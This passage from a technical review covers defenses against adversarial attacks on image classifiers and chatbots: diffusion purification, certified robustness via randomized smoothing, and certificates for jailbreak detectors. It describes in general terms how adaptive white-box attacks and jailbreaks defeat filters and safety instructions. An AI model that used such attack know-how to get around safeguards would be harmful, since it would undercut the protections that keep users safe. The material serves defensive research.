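The results for adversarially trained models support Dong and colleagues' objection about other kinds of change. Chen and colleagues report that their diffusion classifier beats earlier defenses by more than 30 points on average across the three attacks. Much of that lead comes from a very large gap on the bending attack. The model trained against the ℓ2 attack did better than the diffusion classifier on that attack. The bending attack fooled the diffusion classifier on almost none of the pictures it otherwise classified correctly, which could mean that the classifier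 is very robust or that the attack is poorly suited to testing it.

The classifier's lead varied on other datasets. At 8/255 on CIFAR-100, it scored 53.12% against 42.67% for the best adversarially trained model, but the test used only 128 pictures. At 4/255 on 256 larger pictures from ImageNet, grouped into nine broad classes, it scored 58.40% against 56.64%.

A defense can look strong because it makes gradients hard to calculate, which sends attacks in the wrong direction. To check for this, Chen and colleagues compared their main attack, which calculates gradients as if the purifier left the picture unchanged, with one that uses exact gradients. Accuracy was almost the same, at 69.92% and 69.53%, but they could only make the comparison with one purification step because the full five needed too much memory. They also tried an attack designed to produce pictures that the purifier would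 not change, which was slightly weaker than the main one.

The purifier picks a noise level at random for each step. When the team averaged over all the levels instead, the accuracy of an ordinary classifier behind the purifier fell from 71.68% to 2.34% under attack. Chen and colleagues argue that the randomness smooths out the weak spots that attackers exploit, and say they averaged over 100 runs so that it would not distort the attack. The diffusion classifier depended much less on the randomness and still reached 73.24% with the averaged purifier, so the evidence for it is stronger than the evidence for the purifier alone.

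Chen and colleagues designed and ran all of these tests themselves. Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on robustness, since a stronger attack could lower it. DiffPure's developers also measured its 71.29% themselves, before Chen's team attacked it. A follow-up paper instead proves a minimum level of robustness for diffusion classifiers.

The paper lists two limitations. The classifier still runs the network many times for each image, and it uses diffusion models built to generate images, not classify them.

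### Protecting a chatbot

The Robust Diffusion Classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels by calculating a prediction error for each one. This doesn't work for a chatbot's free text, because a picture has too many possible descriptions to list. The classifier could still screen pictures for a few forbidden categories, but the chatbot's own encoder would process any picture that passed.

Likelihood maximization is easier to reuse because it needs no labels, and Chen and colleagues suggest using it to protect vision-language models. But the purified image would then go to an ordinary encoder, which may be as vulnerable to attack as the classifier they blamed for DiffPure's failure.

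In *Fighting Fire with Fire (F3)*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested DiffPure on InstructBLIP, an open multimodal model. It raised the score for answering questions about attacked pictures from 28.88 to 61.64, but answers took 48 to 58 times as long. It also reduced accuracy on questions about clean ImageNet pictures from 81.5% to 62.3%. The team adds that each diffusion model suits a particular kind of picture. One trained on natural scenes may distort a face, and chatbots also have to handle charts and documents. Many newer models accept pictures of varying sizes, while DiffPure works at a fixed size. DiffPure is therefore harder to add to any given model than Dong and colleagues suggested.

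F3, the team's own purifier, needs no diffusion model. It uses the multimodal model's attention, the numbers that determine how much each part of the picture contributes to the first word of the answer. An attack distorts this attention. F3 adds random noise to a copy of the attacked picture, which usually doesn't fix the answer but brings the attention closer to that for the clean picture. It then changes the attacked picture, by up to 32/255, to move its attention toward the copy's. The resulting picture looks noisier, but the model answers better.

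In the direct comparison on InstructBLIP, F3 scored 52.52, lower than DiffPure, but took only about four times as long as no defense. It also lowered the score on clean pictures from 75.95 to 63.26. When the attack was designed to account for F3, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 60.23, compared with 76.19 on clean pictures and 43.08 with the best of three simpler defenses. That attack had a budget of 8/255 and only 20 steps. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a newer model, dropped further, from 80.47 to 50.94.

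Researchers disagree about whether random noise is enough by itself. Zhang and colleagues found that it barely helped InstructBLIP. Malik and co-authors found that it raised LLaVA's robustness from near zero to about the level of robustly trained models, even when the attacker knew the defender would add noise. The two teams also used different attacks. Malik's team recommends noise only as a practical defense against attackers with limited knowledge, because the protection didn't hold against fully white-box attackers who adapted to it.

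## What certified defenses guarantee, and what they cost

DiffPure proved less robust than reported when Chen's team attacked it harder, and the same could happen to the Robust Diffusion Classifier. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) describe the same cycle among earlier defenses in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*. Adversarial training stopped simple one-step attacks, so researchers built multi-step ones. A defense called distillation countered those, but researchers then broke it too. A certified defense, by contrast, comes with a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the model's answer on a given input, whichever attack produces the change.

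### Randomized smoothing

The usual way to get such a proof for a large network is randomized smoothing. The defender makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, runs a classifier on all of them and takes the majority vote. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. If the winning label gets at least a share pA of the votes and every other label gets at most pB, no change with an ℓ2 size below R can alter the result:

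R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. With σ = 0.25, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, R is 0.125 × 4.65, or about 0.58. With a closer vote of 0.8 to 0.2, R falls to 0.21.

The proof works for any classifier because a small change to the picture only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies. The old and new clouds mostly overlap, which limits how many votes can change. More noise increases the overlap but makes the pictures harder to recognize.

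Nobody can calculate pA exactly, so the defender estimates it from a sample, and the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence. The sample size also limits the radius. If all 10,000 copies get the same label, the defender can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that pA is at least 0.9993, which gives a radius of 0.80 at σ = 0.25. With 100,000 matching copies, the largest possible radius is 0.95.

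### Certifying a diffusion classifier

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) applied this to their own defense in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, first titled *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier*. Because a diffusion classifier averages its prediction errors over random noise, its output can't change arbitrarily fast. The team proved a Lipschitz bound, which is a limit on that rate of change:

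|p(y | x + δ) − p(y | x)| ≤ L‖δ‖₂, where L = (1/(2√2)) · (√(2/π) + 2/√D) · (1/T) Σ_t w_t/σ_t

Here δ is the attacker's change, D is the number of pixel values, T is the number of noise levels, w_t is the weight at level t, and σ_t is the amount of noise at that level. As the picture changes, the correct label's probability can fall at rate L while another label's rises at rate L. The certified radius is therefore the gap between the two probabilities divided by 2L.

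That gap can't exceed 1, which limits the radius to 0.39 with the classifier's weights. The average radius was 0.156. The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that the output changes at the maximum rate all the way from the original picture to the altered one. When the team measured the rate on CIFAR-10 test pictures, it stayed below 0.02, while the proven limit is about 1.3. But measurements at some points can't rule out a higher rate elsewhere.

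Randomized smoothing can give a larger radius because it uses the actual vote on each picture. However, it needs a classifier that can handle noisy pictures, and the original diffusion classifier was designed for clean ones. The team therefore derived two lower bounds on the likelihood of a noisy picture under each label, and built a classifier from each bound.

The first, the Exact Posterior Noised Diffusion Classifier, adds more noise to the noisy picture x_τ. It then estimates a slightly less noisy version both with an exact formula that uses x_τ and with the diffusion model's prediction for each label. It chooses the label with the smallest weighted difference between the two estimates. The team couldn't work out the best weights, and this classifier did much worse than the second.

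The second, the Approximated Posterior Noised Diffusion Classifier, first has the diffusion model clean x_τ without a label. It then tests how well the model can recover the cleaned picture from noisier versions x_t when given each label y:

score(y) = −Σ_t w_t ‖h(x_τ) − h(x_t, y)‖²

Here h is the model's estimate of the clean picture. Using it takes only one extra run of the network and in effect averages the first classifier over many noisy pictures.

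The table gives certified accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size. DensePure, the best earlier method on CIFAR-10, denoises each image with a diffusion model and passes the result to an ordinary classifier.

| Dataset and method | Clean | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, approximated classifier | 91.2% | 82.2% | 70.7% | 54.5% | 38.2% |
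| CIFAR-10, DensePure | 87.6% | 76.6% | 64.6% | 50.4% | 37.4% |
| ImageNet, approximated classifier | 54.4% | 46.3% | 38.3% | 35.2% | 32.8% |
| ImageNet, DensePure | 37.7% | 35.4% | 29.3% | 26.0% | 18.6% |

No single version of the new classifier produces all the results in any row of the table. The results at larger radii come from versions that use more noise, which lowers clean accuracy to 77.3% for the last CIFAR-10 result and to 43.5% for the last two ImageNet results.

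DensePure builds on denoised smoothing, a method from Hadi Salman and others that cleans each noisy copy before an ordinary classifier labels it. Nicholas Carlini and others later used a diffusion model for the cleaning. On CIFAR-10, their version certified 73.8% of images at a radius of 0.25, 41.6% at 0.75 and 31.0% at 1.0. The new classifier leads by 7 to 13 points, even though Carlini's version used extra training data. Using a diffusion classifier isn't enough to produce this lead, since the original one from Chen's team certified only 68.8% at 0.25 when placed behind a denoiser.

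On ImageNet, Carlini's version certified 37.5%, 30.7% and 24.6% at the first three radii. That comparison is less fair, because the denoising methods used small classifiers and no extra data. The team also shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels, because it lacked a suitable diffusion model at full size, and tested only 512 images from each dataset.

Certifying a picture takes an enormous amount of computation. Chen and colleagues give the number of network runs per picture as N × T′ × K, where N is the number of noisy copies, T′ the number of noise levels and K the number of labels. For CIFAR-10, they put the total at 10⁸ runs with 100 noise levels and 10⁹ with 1,000, the setting used for the table. With their stated N of 10,000, the formula gives a tenth of those totals, which is still 100 million runs for one small picture in the larger setting. They put the total for DensePure at 4 × 10⁸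 runs.

Two shortcuts had already reduced the computation. Using the same noisy pictures for every label makes the comparison between labels less random, so fewer noise levels are enough. On ImageNet, a quick first pass discards most of the 1,000 labels before the careful comparison. The team reports that they cut computation by a factor of 10 on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet. They also used a tenth as many noisy copies as earlier studies, which puts their certificates at a disadvantage.

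### How small the guarantees are

An attack that changes every value of a 32-by-32 color picture by 8/255 has an ℓ2 size of 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74. The largest radius in the table is smaller than that, so the Robust Diffusion Classifier's 75.67% accuracy at the 8/255 budget was measured in tests but not proven.

The gap is much wider for the attacks on chatbots. Changing every value of a 224-by-224 picture by 16/255 gives a change with an ℓ2 size of about 24, almost 50 times a radius of 0.5. If an attacker spread a change of size 0.5 evenly over such a picture, each value would move by a third of a step on the 0-to-255 brightness scale.

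An ℓ2 certificate covers some changes that an ℓ∞ budget excludes, such as altering a single value by almost half the brightness range. But an attacker can choose a change the certificate doesn't cover. Cullen and colleagues point out that these guarantees usually don't cover rotating or shifting a picture either.

### Certificates for text

Chen's group next tried to certify defenses for language models. In a 2024 workshop paper, *DiffTextPure*, Chen claimed that existing text defenses have 0% robustness. The current revision of a longer follow-up study, *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025), makes a narrower claim. The team tested input filters, extra safety instructions and a form of adversarial training on three open models. These defenses blocked most attacks prepared without access to them, but almost none that took the whole defense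 into account. The tests used 50 harmful requests and covered only defenses that treat the same prompt the same way every time.

DiffTextPure randomly masks some of a prompt's tokens or replaces them with random ones, has another model restore the text, and passes the result to a language model or a detector of harmful requests. It blocked at least 80% of the white-box attacks, but the researchers call such figures loose upper bounds on robustness, because the randomness makes it hard for an attack to find the best changes to a prompt. So they also derived a certificate for the detector.

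Suppose a detector flags a share pA of the noisy copies of a harmful prompt, and an attacker then changes d tokens in the prompt. The defender wants to know the smallest share of noisy copies that the detector might still flag. The certificate has to hold for every detector that flags a share pA of the original copies.

Finding the worst detector is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one chooses items to pack by their weight and value. Each possible noisy text is an item. Its weight is the probability of getting it from the original prompt, and its value is the probability of getting it from the attacked one. The worst detector is the selection of items that weighs exactly pA in total and has the least value. To find it, the defender sorts the items by value per unit of weight and adds them from lowest to highest until the total weight reaches pA, taking a fraction of the last item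 if necessary. The same method gives the standard formula for Gaussian noise on images.

With masking, there are only two kinds of item. If each token has a probability β of being masked, all d changed tokens are masked with probability β^d, and those copies look the same for both prompts. All the other copies of the original prompt still contain a token that the attacker removed, so they have no value. The worst detector flags those first, which leaves a guaranteed share of

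pA − (1 − β^d)

With β = 0.1, pA = 0.999 and two changed tokens, this is 0.999 − 0.99 = 0.009, and with three it is zero.

To get a useful guarantee from such small numbers, the researchers set the detector to block a prompt if more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies look harmful, or about one in 22,000. They chose this threshold because the detector flagged none of 100,000 noisy copies of each harmless test prompt. They didn't check the false-alarm rate on a separate set of prompts. When they raised the threshold to 10% in a smaller test, the average certified radius fell to zero. Each certificate also required a million noisy copies.

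The certificates for a detector based on GPT-4o cover an average of 2.02 changed tokens anywhere in the prompt, compared with 1.02 to 1.86 for the open models. For attacks that add text at the end, the average with Llama 3 is 6.41. An earlier version of the paper describes this figure as the length of the added text, but the revision defines it as the number of replaced tokens within a padded region. The guarantees don't cover inserted or deleted tokens, or the long, natural-sounding prompts that people write to get around safety rules.

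A larger radius isn't always possible or desirable, because changing a few words can make a harmful request harmless. Under the paper's Human Bound, if removing K tokens eliminates the harmful meaning, the correct judgment can stay the same for at most K − 1 changes. The bound averaged 2.12 for the paper's prompts, based on the researchers' own annotations, so the certified radius of 2.02 is close to the maximum. One version of the defense reached 2.76 because GPT-4o, which restored the text, could reconstruct a harmful request even after its key words were removed.

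The Bayesian Bound also accounts for the noise, which hides all K key tokens at once with probability β^K, so pA can't exceed 1 − β^K. When the team repeated each request five times to make longer prompts, the Human Bound rose to 14.60 but the Bayesian Bound rose only to 7.96, and the certificate with random replacement reached 6.62. Most of the gap between the certificate and the Human Bound on these prompts comes from adding noise to every word at the same rate, regardless of its importance.

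These results weaken the Bard study's expectation that adversarial text would be easier to defend against than adversarial images, at least when the attacker knows the whole defense. Robustness may even be harder to prove for text. An image classifier with pA = 0.6 still gets a small certified radius, about 0.06 at σ = 0.25, while a text detector with pA = 0.9 may get none. But the text guarantee is measured in tokens and the image guarantee in ℓ2 distance, so they aren't comparable, and the team didn't attack the same model through both text and images.

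### Certifying a chatbot's vision encoder

Taking a vote doesn't work for a chatbot's free text, so Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, certify the image embedding instead. Their method averages the embeddings of many noisy copies of a picture. For any change of ℓ2 size up to ε, it guarantees that

cosine similarity ≥ 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1

The similarity measures how closely the averaged embedding of the attacked picture matches the ordinary embedding of the clean one, where 1 means they point in the same direction. S is ½(1 + the average similarity between noisy and clean embeddings). If that average is 0.9 and σ is 0.5, the guaranteed similarity is about 0.75 for a change of size 0.25 and about 0.48 for a change of size 0.5.

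Ordinary encoders handle noise poorly, so the team added a small denoiser before the encoder and another small network after it, without retraining the encoder. This raised the average radius within which CLIP's similarity stays above 0.5 from 0.101 to 0.455. SigLIP 2, a newer encoder, reached 0.514.

The guarantee is more useful for some tasks than for others. With SigLIP 2, the team certified 81% of pictures at a radius of 0.5 when sorting them into 50 ImageNet classes, but at most 16% when picking the best-matching caption from a large set. Many captions are similar, so a small shift in the embedding can change which one fits best. A chatbot can describe a picture in far more ways, and the proof doesn't cover what it writes.

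For chatbots, Xia and colleagues therefore relied on tests. Under three white-box attacks at 16/255, LLaVA-1.5-7B described 1 to 3% of 100 pictures correctly without the defense and 63 to 71% with it. Using an adversarially trained encoder instead gave 18 to 44%. With the defense, accuracy on clean pictures stayed at 92%. The defense needs far less computation here because it uses eight noisy copies per picture instead of the 10,000 needed for a certificate.

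But these attacks are far larger than the certified radius, so a stronger one could still succeed, as the team's own tests of the encoder suggest. With an ℓ2 budget of 8, a standard attack left 80% of CLIP's embeddings similar to the originals, while a stronger one left only 5% similar. Classification accuracy barely fell, but the attack targeted the embedding, not the label.

### Whether the guarantees match real threats

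Even within its radius, a certificate shows only that the answer stays the same, not that it is right. If an attacker has already altered a picture so that a classifier calls a panda a bus, the classifier may certify "bus." So a certificate can't reveal whether someone has tampered with an input, as Cullen and colleagues stress. It helps only if the attacker's total change is smaller than the radius and the model was right about the original. They add that attackers who can see the certificates can use them to guide their attacks, and they worry that the word "guarantee" will lead companies to neglect other protections. They accept that a partial guarantee can still improve security, but think "security theater" is more likely.

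Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raise a broader objection in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. They consider resistance to small changes necessary but not sufficient for image classifiers, and note that even this "toy" problem remains largely unsolved after a decade. Limiting the size of the change makes sense for images because if a picture of a cat is changed into a picture of a dog, "dog" is the correct answer. Jailbreaks have no such natural limit, since a model should never give harmful help, whatever the input. Without that limit, Rando and colleagues see little hope of principled defenses.

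This objection applies most directly to users who attack their own chatbot. Guarantees against small changes are more relevant to hidden attacks on other people's chatbots, but the radii proved so far are too small to cover many changes that people wouldn't notice.
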